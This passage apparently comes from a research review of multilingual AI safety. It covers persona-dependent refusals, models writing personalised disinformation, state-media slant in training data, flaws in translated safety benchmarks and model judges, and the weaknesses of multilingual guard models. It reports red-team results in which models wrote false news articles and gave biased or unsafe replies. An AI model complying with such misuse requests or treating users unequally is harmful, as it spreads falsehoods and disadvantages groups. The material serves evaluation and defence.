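They then trained Llama 3.2 1B to refuse these attacks, leaving out every prompt about Native Americans. Its resistance to attacks on that group still rose from 32% to 73%, so refusals can carry over from one group to another, as they do between languages. Post-training can therefore strengthen protection for a neglected group, but the experiment doesn't show what caused the neglect. The researchers also didn't test whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

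### What a model infers about the user

A language model computes each word of its reply from the whole conversation, including anything the user has mentioned about themselves. It learns in pretraining which opinions and interests tend to go with which kinds of people. A user's passing remark about themselves can therefore change the reply even when it is irrelevant to the question.

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 with simulated users who stated their age, gender, ethnicity or favourite American football team, and the model's refusals varied with all of these. Fans of teams with more conservative fan bases tended to get a more conservative pattern of refusals (correlation 0.42). GPT-3.5 seems to have inferred users' politics from their team. The effect probably depends on both pretraining, where the model learned that association, and post-training, where it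 learned to refuse political requests.

A user's stated identity can also affect how models answer ordinary questions. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier experiment in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues added short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate, and withheld answers more often, when the biography described someone with little education, weak English or a background outside the United States.

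In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models played the part of women answering a survey about abortion. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that refused outright. It refused for 8.1% of the White personas and 75.0% of those whose race was given as "Other". A persona counted as refused if the model failed to complete the survey in at least one of three attempts, so the failure rate for a single attempt would be lower.

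These experiments measured unequal treatment. Testing whether someone could exploit it by lying about their identity to obtain a harmful answer would require a different experiment, closer to Lee and Seong's.

### False stories for a chosen audience

A request can also specify who will read the answer. Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, asked eight models to write news articles in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi supporting 324 false claims. They sent each request without specifying a reader and then for 150 invented readers who differed in country, generation and political orientation.

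The table shows how often the models wrote the article without a disclaimer. It leaves out incomplete or garbled replies, which made up 30% of Vicuna's output when it wrote for a specified reader.

| Model | No reader specified | Reader specified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% |
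| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |

Overall, specifying a reader raised the rate from 78.2% to 82.2%. An earlier English-only study, *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), also found that personalisation led to fewer refusals. Leite and colleagues report the increase in that study as 1.7%.

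The effect was largest in English, where the rate rose from 75.6% to 83.5%. In Hindi it barely changed, from 80.3% to 80.4%. English was therefore safer than Hindi when the request specified no reader, but less safe when it did. Most of the models were also worse at tailoring their Hindi articles, so the instruction may have had less influence there.

This is a test of deliberate misuse, but the reader's identity contributed little to its success, since most of the models wrote most of the articles anyway. The personalised prompts also asked for specific local and cultural detail, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reader from that of a more elaborate request. Studies of cultural adaptation have the same problem. Gemma labelled the replies, including its own, and its labels matched human labels less well in Portuguese than in English, so labelling errors could explain part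 of the average four-point change.

Personalisation had a clearer effect on the articles' content. Personalised articles contained 4.3 different persuasion techniques on average, compared with 3.0 in the general versions, so personalisation may increase the harm more than the success rate. The study didn't investigate whether the weak safeguards came from pretraining or safety training.

### State media in the training text

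Governments can influence what a model learns without contacting its developer. They publish a lot of freely available text, and some also restrict what everyone else can publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence from training text to model answers, mainly for China, in *State media control influences large language models*.

CulturaX is an open collection of training text derived from Common Crawl. About 1.6% of its 189 million Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the government had scripted or that appeared on an official study app. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword.

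Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training text, so the researchers looked for traces of it. They gave models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. That was at least as high as the rate for typical phrases from the Chinese web.

The team then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further pretrained Llama 2 13B on different sets of Chinese documents and gave each version ordinary English post-training. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Other state-controlled news and a random sample of Chinese web text had weaker effects.

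In one example, when the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

This is direct evidence that pretraining text can slant political answers, since the researchers changed the text and observed the result. The effect could be smaller in a commercial model, because Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese and the new articles came at the end of its pretraining instead of being mixed in from the start.

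Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. They showed no preference when the questions weren't about China. The pattern also held for questions from real users, and the team later replicated the comparison on newer models.

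Waight and colleagues extended the work to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the study did not show that any government was targeting language models. The researchers believe the influence has been unintentional so far, but warn that their findings give governments a reason to influence models deliberately.

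### Pretraining or post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They asked seven small open models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had entered another country's airspace.

Six of the seven models were reportedly near neutral before post-training. After post-training, the three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which went from roughly neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1.

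The title of Bladon and Bent's paper is too strong. Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. Mistral, one of the supposedly neutral models, almost never gave a usable answer before post-training, and another result described as near neutral was odds of about two to one against China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a model may also have preferences before post-training that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

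The two studies' findings are compatible. Slanted pretraining text can affect a model's answers even after post-training, as the Llama experiment showed, and post-training can add a much larger slant, as it did in Qwen. The difference between a commercial model's Chinese and English answers could come from either stage, since its post-training examples may also differ between languages.

Language had a less consistent effect in the tests by Bladon and Bent. Five of the seven post-trained models favoured China more when the questions were in Chinese, but Qwen favoured it less. The average shift was slightly larger than in the same models before post-training, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

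In the widest test of language so far, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate, in 112 languages, their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. Subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones gives a balance from −100 (fully on Ukraine's side) to 100 (fully on Russia's).

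The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that the balance correlated with how favourably people there view Russia (0.57 across 35 countries) and how much aid their governments have given Ukraine (−0.71 across 41).

Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging has entered the training text, but didn't trace it there. A shortage of training text in some languages could explain part of the pattern. If a model processes a statement poorly, it may give a score near the middle, which would look like a shift towards Russia. This explanation can't easily account for the results in Russian or Mandarin, which have plenty of training text.

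*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that switching the language changed their positions more than any other method tested. The paper takes this as a sign that some of the bias comes from pretraining. DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government while the other models mostly didn't, which suggests that the developer also influences a model's positions.

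### Slanted answers and harmful requests

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese views of historical events. The models favoured some countries' versions, and simple instructions to avoid bias had a limited effect.

Developers can also intervene earlier by filtering the pretraining text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers tried to remove Russian state propaganda. They cite official lists of websites linked to state-controlled media, and they also filter Russian text by topic because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. A list of websites alone would probably miss a lot of propaganda. In the Chinese text that Waight and colleagues examined, only 12% of the documents that matched state media came from known government or news sites.

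None of this shows that a national slant weakens refusals. In the political studies, models were asked for opinions and explanations, and a one-sided answer isn't a failed refusal. For this reason, *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures whether a model's analysis of a conflict depends on the countries involved, separates unequal treatment from refusals.

If a false official story dominates the text in some language, a model may not recognise a request to spread that story as disinformation, but this idea still needs a direct test. Leite and colleagues' results don't support it, since Russian had the most refusals in seven of their eight models. However, their false claims came from fact-checking collections and weren't chosen to match any government's official story. They also tested twice as many personalised requests in Russian as in Portuguese or Hindi, which may exaggerate the contrast with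 those two languages, but they tested just as many in English.

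## How tests measure the gap and where they err

In most multilingual safety tests, testers translate harmful requests from an English collection, send every version to a model, and have people or a model judge grade the replies. They then compare each language's average grade with the English average. A mistake at any step can look like a difference in safety, and grading is probably the weakest step.

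### From an English prompt to a reply

The joint test by national AI safety institutes shows how much can go wrong before anyone grades a reply. Vij and colleagues drew 699 English prompts from three public collections, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes translated them into nine languages, by hand or with software, and native speakers checked the translations. For some languages, the institutes used only part of the set.

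Translation software repeatedly mixed Mandarin into its Cantonese translations, and a native speaker had to correct much of the text. Without those corrections, the test would partly have measured the models' safety in Mandarin.

A correctly translated prompt can also fail to test what it was meant to test. One prompt involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese graders judged replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired at the start of 2016. A model that helped someone copy the poem there would have done nothing wrong, but a grader who followed the original criteria would have marked the reply as a failure.

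The model then has to understand the prompt. When a tester asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, one model replied in a mixture of Telugu and English that he was a famous film star, and added incomprehensible text about a village in the United States. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for deflections like this.

A model's lack of skill in a language can also look like caution. Madhava Gaikwad's small test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* included requests for copyrighted text. The model reproduced English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in one of the low-resource languages, so it seemed to respect copyright better in that language. Gaikwad left these requests out of the results.

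### How to check a judge

To check a model judge, researchers have people grade some of the same replies. Suppose people read 100 replies and find 20 of them harmful. The judge flags 30 replies, and 15 of those are among the 20. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 15/30, or 50%. Its recall, the share of harmful replies that it flags, is 15/20, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1:

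F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.60. The judge and the people agree on 80 of the 100 replies, which sounds better, but a judge that called every reply harmless would also agree with them on 80. Chance-corrected agreement, often written as κ (kappa), allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge flagged 30% of replies at random and the people flagged 20% at random, they would agree on 62% of the replies (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8). So κ is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47. For the judge that never flags anything, κ is 0.

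None of these measures shows whether a judge creates a gap between languages or hides one. In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 replies in each language:

| Language | Harmful replies | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 90 | 9 | 9.9% |
| Language A | 100 | 90 | 108 | 19.8% |
| Language B | 200 | 90 | 8 | 9.8% |

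The model is equally safe in English and language A, but the judge's false alarms make it look half as safe in A. In language B, the model gives twice as many harmful replies as in English, but the judge misses so many of them that the measured gap disappears. Yet in both A and B, the judge makes 118 errors, agrees with people 88.2% of the time, and has an F1 of 0.60 and a κ of 0.54. To correct the measured rates, a tester needs to know how many of the errors are false alarms and how many are misses.

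### Judges chosen in English

Lee and colleagues were unusually thorough in checking the judges for ROK-FORTRESS, the Korean and English benchmark. Two people answered 1,489 of the yes-or-no grading questions and agreed 94.0% of the time (κ = 0.874). The researchers then formed every possible panel of three from 24 judge configurations, 2,024 in all, and compared each panel's majority vote with the human answers.

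The panel of judge models that did best on the original English prompts had an F1 of 0.882, but its F1 was 0.754 on prompts that were in Korean and adapted to a Korean setting. A different panel reached 0.855 on those prompts, so models can grade Korean replies. A team that tested its judges only in English would have missed the better panel for Korean.

The size of that fall is uncertain. The best of 2,024 panels scored well partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to other prompts. The sample was also small, with 97 tasks. If each task appeared in all of its versions, only 36 had an adapted Korean version. For their main results, Lee and colleagues used a single panel whose F1 stayed between 0.783 and 0.864 across all four versions.

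Some judges also refuse to grade. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge but graded only 77.4% of the items. If a judge tends to decline to grade the most dangerous replies, leaving those out would make the tested model look safer than it is.

### Harm that judges miss

For TukaBench, the benchmark in African languages, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 replies as jailbroken, refused or deflected. The replies came from five models, each answering the same 50 prompts in six languages. The researchers then compared the majority label for each reply with the label from GPT-4.1, the judge.

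GPT-4.1 agreed with people 80% of the time in the language with the most resources and about 60% of the time in two of those with the fewest. Agreement was lowest, at 57%, in the only language with a non-Latin script, even though that language has more resources than several of the others. Akinode and colleagues suspect the script is the reason, which is plausible but hard to establish from one language. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, agreed with people somewhat more often overall (69.5% and 68.2%, against 65.1% for GPT-4.1), and both also did worst in the language with the non-Latin script.

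These figures aren't corrected for chance. The native speakers used the three labels about equally often, so a judge that guessed would match them about a third of the time. Correcting for this puts GPT-4.1's κ at roughly 0.48.

The errors seem to run mostly in one direction. These are averages over the same five models and six languages:

| Grader | Refused | Jailbroken | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
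| GPT-4.1, all harmful prompts | 65.9% | 18.4% | 15.8% |
| Native speakers, 50 prompts | 34.9% | 32.7% | 32.3% |

The 50 prompts may have been harder than the rest, but if they were typical, GPT-4.1 labelled as refusals many replies that native speakers considered harmful or off-target, and it found little more than half of the harm that the speakers found.

This casts doubt on TukaBench's findings that the rates of harmful answers in English and African languages were nearly equal, and that Grok-4's rate was much lower in African languages (9.0%) than in English (23.1%). Native speakers put Grok-4's rate in the African languages at 20.0%, which would remove most of the difference. But nobody checked the English labels in the same way, and GPT-4.1 may have missed harm in English too.

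In the joint test by the safety institutes, the judge also tended to be too lenient. It disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. The most common reason was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about DNA testing a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human graders rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

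The judge and the human graders disagreed most in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japanese has more web text than almost any other language. In Swahili, a low-resource language, they disagreed less than 5% of the time. A language's resource tier is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will work in it. The human graders may also have differed in strictness, since each institute graded its own languages. They shared a guide, but a strict team would disagree with a lenient judge more often than a lenient team would.

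### A two-hour test in six languages

Gaikwad's test, published in September 2026, illustrates how these errors combine. It ran on a laptop in about two hours. A small model translated the requests into five languages, and a small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, labelled the replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to about 9% of the translated requests and none of the untranslated ones.

In the five other languages, most of the unsafe replies came from requests that included a passage of background text. Of the 125 replies to these requests, 24 (19%) were unsafe, compared with 11 of 250 (4%) for ordinary requests. A translation model is more likely to make mistakes in longer prompts, so the higher rate could reflect bad translation as much as weak safeguards.

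Gaikwad says that the test can't separate the effects of translation errors, mistakes by the guard model, a lack of pretraining text and cultural framing. A partial check on translation kept only the prompts for which two translation systems gave reasonably similar results, and this changed the rate in each language by at most 2.4 points. There was no such check on the guard model. If it wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless replies in the other languages and none in English, the test would have produced the same result even if no answer was harmful. In one language, the rate for requests with background text was 24%, or six replies, and no speaker of the language has read them.

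The test shows that almost anyone has the resources to run a rough check. Such a check is better for identifying languages that need a closer look than for measuring how unsafe the model is in them.

### What averages hide

In the last step, testers combine the grades. Vij and colleagues found slightly weaker safeguards outside English when averaging over different types of harm. Defences against attempts to override instructions were the weakest, especially in other languages. The average alone would have hidden a weakness in English on privacy, where acceptable replies were less common than in the best other language, by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

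Averages also don't show chance variation. The institutes graded one run per language, after repeated runs in English and Japanese gave similar enough results. Migone found that model rankings are especially unstable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, advises against relying on a single score. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends reporting results separately by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often graders disagreed. It also recommends checking a model judge in each language before relying on it.

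### Singapore's challenge

Another approach is to have people from each culture write the prompts. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. A partner institution in each country helped choose them. Each country's experts tested three of four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya and the South-East Asian model SEA-LION.

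Before the event, the experts listed the prejudices that mattered most in their countries, starting from an American bias benchmark. The Indian team added caste, which the benchmark doesn't cover. The Vietnamese team pointed out that age bias in Vietnam tends to work against the young. A test that only translated the American questions would probably have missed both.

The participants looked for stereotypes instead of failed refusals and had to write as ordinary users, without jailbreaks. One asked the model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, matching local stereotypes.

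Participants flagged replies that they considered biased, and annotators accepted or rejected each one. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives these counts:

| Type of bias | Accepted, English | Accepted, regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47.2%) | 245 of 352 (69.6%) |
| Geography and national identity | 88 of 180 (48.9%) | 214 of 330 (64.8%) |
| Race, religion and ethnicity | 115 of 207 (55.6%) | 190 of 298 (63.8%) |
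| Socio-economic | 67 of 145 (46.2%) | 186 of 281 (66.2%) |
| Specific to one country | 35 of 79 (44.3%) | 92 of 119 (77.3%) |
| Total | 408 of 829 (49.2%) | 927 of 1,380 (67.2%) |

An online round in December drew 308 people from seven countries, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 flagged replies.

IMDA takes the higher share in regional languages as a sign that safeguards may be weaker there, but warns that the results are only indicative. They are weak evidence for a gap because the percentages are shares of flagged replies and don't measure how often the models gave biased answers. People also earned points for each accepted reply and may have been better at provoking bias in their own language. IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English replies, while an annotator from each country scored the regional ones, and a difference in strictness could produce much of the 18-point gap.

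The challenge is more useful as a source of test material. In 86.1% of the accepted cases from the in-person event, a single prompt produced the bias, so testers can easily reuse those prompts on other models.

### Tests by governments and developers

The safety institutes' ten-language test was the second of three joint exercises. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, the first tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025 and describes a third on AI agents.

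In the second exercise, human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and the rate for every language was within about 10 to 15 points of the rate for English. The institutes didn't say which model got which score. Both models are now old, so the exercise's methods are more useful than its scores.

Developers also test their own models, but a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues found that many publish little about languages other than English. Published results can also be hard to interpret, because a finished product may combine a model with separate filters. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both, and recommends testing them separately.

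### Languages and settings without tests

Most safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages. The Frontier Model Forum says the concentration in English is especially strong in tests for help with advanced cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Translating these tests requires people who know both the language and the science, and sending the prompts to outside translators or online translation services could leak dangerous details. Export controls may also restrict who can see the prompts.

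English-only tests of this kind could also miss cases where a model refuses equally often in every language but gives more dangerous help in one of them. This could happen because some technical knowledge is mainly available in languages other than English. To measure the difference, testers would need to know what a person could already find by searching the web in that language. The Forum lists such baselines as future work.

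Cultural settings have even less coverage. The Singapore challenge tested only for stereotypes, in nine Asian countries, and TukaBench covers only seven African languages. Little research examines how local laws and institutions change the danger of a reply about weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on biological materials, where information that is fairly harmless elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker.

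Running more prompts won't necessarily fill these gaps. Gaikwad argues that automated testing searches a fixed list of harms efficiently but can't easily reveal that the list is incomplete. He compares this with cryptography in the early 1990s, when researchers concentrated on the mathematics of bank security while nearly all cash-machine fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Outsiders found many of the attacks those researchers had overlooked.

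The languages with the least text are the hardest to test properly. Akinode and colleagues left them out of TukaBench because they couldn't be sure of finding enough translators and native-speaking graders, and they warn that their results may understate the problems in those languages.

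## Guard models and translation before screening

Developers can screen prompts and replies with a guard model instead of relying on the chat model to refuse. But they train most multilingual guards on safety examples machine-translated from English. These guards can miss harm expressed in local terms and flag harmless messages that look like abuse. Translating every message into English before screening avoids some of these errors but introduces others.

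### How a guard model classifies a message

Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical guard model. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a language model that receives a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation, then labels the message safe, unsafe or controversial. If the message isn't safe, it also names a category, such as violence or self-harm. When it checks a reply, it records whether the chat model refused.

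Qwen3Guard uses the label "controversial" for cases where reasonable policies differ. The operator counts these cases as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The choice of mode matters much more outside English. On a multilingual test of toxic prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard had an English F1 of 92.1 out of 100 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode. Its average over 30 languages with little or no safety data of their own was 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode.

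The guard's headline scores use whichever mode did better on each test. On seven sets of English prompts, this gives an average of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for a rival guard, PolyGuard. But an operator has to choose a mode in advance, and with either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's.

### What 17 and 119 languages mean

PolyGuard (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 languages. Of its 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million come from an English dataset or are machine translations of it, and the translations keep their English labels. The rest come from real conversations with chatbots.

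Annotators checked 50 examples in each of the 16 non-English languages, and the majority label for the translation nearly always matched the one for the original. But the annotators agreed only moderately with one another about what was harmful (0.46 after correcting for chance), so some of the labels were doubtful even before translation.

Even a perfect translation keeps the legal assumptions behind the English labels and any gaps in the data, such as the absence of local insults like "banana".

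Qwen3Guard's developers say it supports 119 languages and dialects. Almost half of its 1.19 million training examples are in Chinese or English, and the developers translated their data into 15 additional languages. That leaves roughly 100 languages with few or no safety examples. In those languages, the guard depends on what the underlying model learned in pretraining and on how well its safety training in other languages transfers.

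### Hate without slurs and harmless look-alikes

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, tested both guards directly, along with a keyword list and a toxicity classifier. It used sentences in 11 languages that native speakers had written or checked for an existing hate-speech test. In each language, 138 to 145 sentences expressed hate without a slur, swear word or explicit insult. At least 418 others were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it.

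The table shows the error rates of the two larger guards:

| Language of the sentences | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Mandarin and seven European languages | 23.0–31.1% | 9.3–24.3% | 58.9–65.4% | 1.4–5.7% |
| A medium-resource language | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
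| A language in Latin letters instead of its usual script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard caught nearly all the hate in the first nine languages but also flagged about six in ten harmless sentences. Both guards missed far more hate in the last two languages, although PolyGuard's training data includes both languages. That data may include little text in the last language written in Latin letters, since translation software normally uses a language's usual script.

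A larger guard didn't help those two languages much. Their AUC went from about 0.55 with the smallest Qwen3Guard to between 0.54 and 0.59 with the 8B version, barely better than chance. In the other nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

Both guards flagged the fewest harmless sentences in the language written in Latin letters, but they also missed the most hate in that language. Reporting only false alarms would therefore make it look like the best-served language.

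With 11 languages, some will look worse than others by chance. The researchers estimated how large these differences would be by shuffling the results between languages. The gap between the highest and lowest false-alarm rates was 11.2 points for the larger Qwen3Guard and 12.3 for PolyGuard, about what chance would produce. The gaps in missed hate, 68.6 and 39.3 points, were much too large to be chance. So the test shows that the guards protect some languages less than others, but not that false-alarm rates differ between languages. The paper also claims that PolyGuard over-flags and under-protects the same language most. This holds only if the language written in Latin letters is excluded, and the over-flagging result could be due to chance.

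The false-alarm rates are far higher than in everyday use because the harmless sentences were chosen to be confusing. Both guards are also meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. Still, native speakers could usually tell hateful sentences from harmless ones, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each kind) between 0.70 and 0.99. The five systems scored reliably lower than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

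More broadly, the paper proposes that guards should recognise behaviour, such as an adult asking a child to keep a secret, because behaviour varies less between languages than vocabulary does. The paper doesn't test this. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems, so they have a stake in the idea.

### CultureGuard's adapted examples

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's process for fixing training data before translating it. A language model picks out the examples tied to a particular culture, about a quarter of an English safety dataset, and another model rewrites them for the cultures of eight target languages. For instance, a question about a fake Social Security card becomes one about a fake Aadhaar card, an Indian identity document.

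Four models then vote on whether each rewritten example is safe, and only examples whose result matches the original label are kept. After Google Translate translates the data, another check discards examples whose safety label changes when they are translated back into English.

The vote protects against careless rewriting, but it also discards examples that are harmless in one country and harmful in another. A guard trained this way can learn Indian versions of American harms, but probably not harms that have no American equivalent.

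Cultural adaptation raised the guard's average F1 only slightly, from 81.7 with plain translation to 82.8 across eight test scores in nine languages. Most of this gain came from two test sets, PolyGuard's and XSafety, which consist mainly of translated English prompts. On CultureGuard's own test set, where adaptation should matter most, the gain was less than one point. The adapted examples may have helped by making the training data more varied rather than by teaching the guard about other cultures. After the team added synthetic jailbreak examples and stricter filtering, the average reached 84.2, about a point above PolyGuard.

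*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* says that native speakers validated the CultureGuard data, but Joshi and colleagues mention only automatic checks and manual inspection of a small subset. They admit that some examples were unchanged or only superficially edited. The same review describes LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier for Singapore. Its developers used local mixed-language text and found that adding naively translated data made the classifier worse.

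Joshi and colleagues also found that safety training carries over to new languages. Training on four languages instead of two raised the average F1 across 17 languages from 79.1 to 84.3 on their own prompts, and training on 12 added only another point. This supports claims of coverage beyond the training languages, but most of the 17 have plenty of text on the web.

### Tests in African and South-East Asian languages

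*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages. Doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote questions, and GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in the expert's country. Other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks them. Google Translate translated the rules and the conversations.

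The guards had to identify the conversations that broke the rules. Their F1 scores were:

| Guard | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |

About half of the conversations break the rules, so a guard that flagged all of them would score around 67. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard scored below that even in English, and CultureGuard scored no higher than that when both the conversations and the rules were in an African language. These three guards are at a disadvantage on this test because they apply fixed harm categories and weren't built to follow new rules. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which reads the rules along with the conversation, scored much higher,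 but it still lost 12 points when the conversation was in an African language and another 7 when the rules were too.

Bad translation may explain part of the second drop. An automatic check scored the translated rules much lower than the translated conversations in most languages. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the worst translations, including all those in an eleventh language, but some errors probably remained. For now, an operator may do better to leave the rules in English, even when users write in another language.

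Guards also fail in different ways. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested guards on about 1,000 prompts, labelled by native speakers, in each of ten African languages. Nearly half the guards had an F1 of 53.1 or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the others, including PolyGuard, leaned towards false alarms.

The same team trained a guard with 270 million parameters on local scenarios, and it was competitive with guards up to 30 times larger. This is encouraging for operators with little computing power. However, xAI's Grok 3 wrote both the training and the test prompts, so the guard may have partly learned Grok's style.

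*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 models scored on average 5 to 6 points lower in seven South-East Asian languages than in English. The type of request made a much bigger difference than the language. On prompts that native speakers had written about local topics, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 97.3 in English and 95.7 in the local languages. On requests for content about things people shouldn't do in a particular country, it scored 56.7 in English and 47.4 in the local languages.

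Those two sets aren't strictly comparable, because the score depends partly on how many of the prompts are harmful. People also disagreed more about cultural content, such as whether criticism of Thailand's royal family is unsafe, so some of the errors may be cases with no agreed answer. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model built for the region. In its developers' own tests, the largest version's score varied by less than one point between the local languages.

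### Translating before screening

Another approach is to translate each message into English, identify the request, and apply one English policy to it. This is a form of normalisation, which means converting different ways of saying something into one standard form. Operators can then use English guards, which have the most training data, and the same request should get the same decision in every language.

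There is some evidence that translation helps. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared translating text and then running an English toxicity classifier with using classifiers that read the original language. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifiers hadn't been trained on similar data. The benefit was greater in languages with more resources and better translation software, so translation helps least in the languages where guard models tend to be weakest.

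Translation can also change how harmful a message looks. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) distinguishes added toxicity, where the translation is more toxic than the original, from deleted toxicity, where it is less toxic. Added toxicity would make a screening system flag harmless messages, while deleted toxicity would make it miss harmful ones. The paper concentrates on added toxicity because users complain about it more, but deleted toxicity is the more serious problem for safety. For example, MultiJail's translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up.

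The errors are especially likely in dialects, mixed-language text and languages with complex word forms, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). A correct translation can also lose cultural meaning, so that the insult "banana" refers only to the fruit. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) warns that implicit or context-dependent toxicity may disappear.

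Reducing a message to its underlying request removes still more context. A teacher might ask how pupils sneak notes into exams so that she can catch them. If the system shortens this to "how to sneak notes into an exam", it loses the purpose that makes the question harmless. Applying a single policy also requires knowing which country the person is in, because the law may differ.

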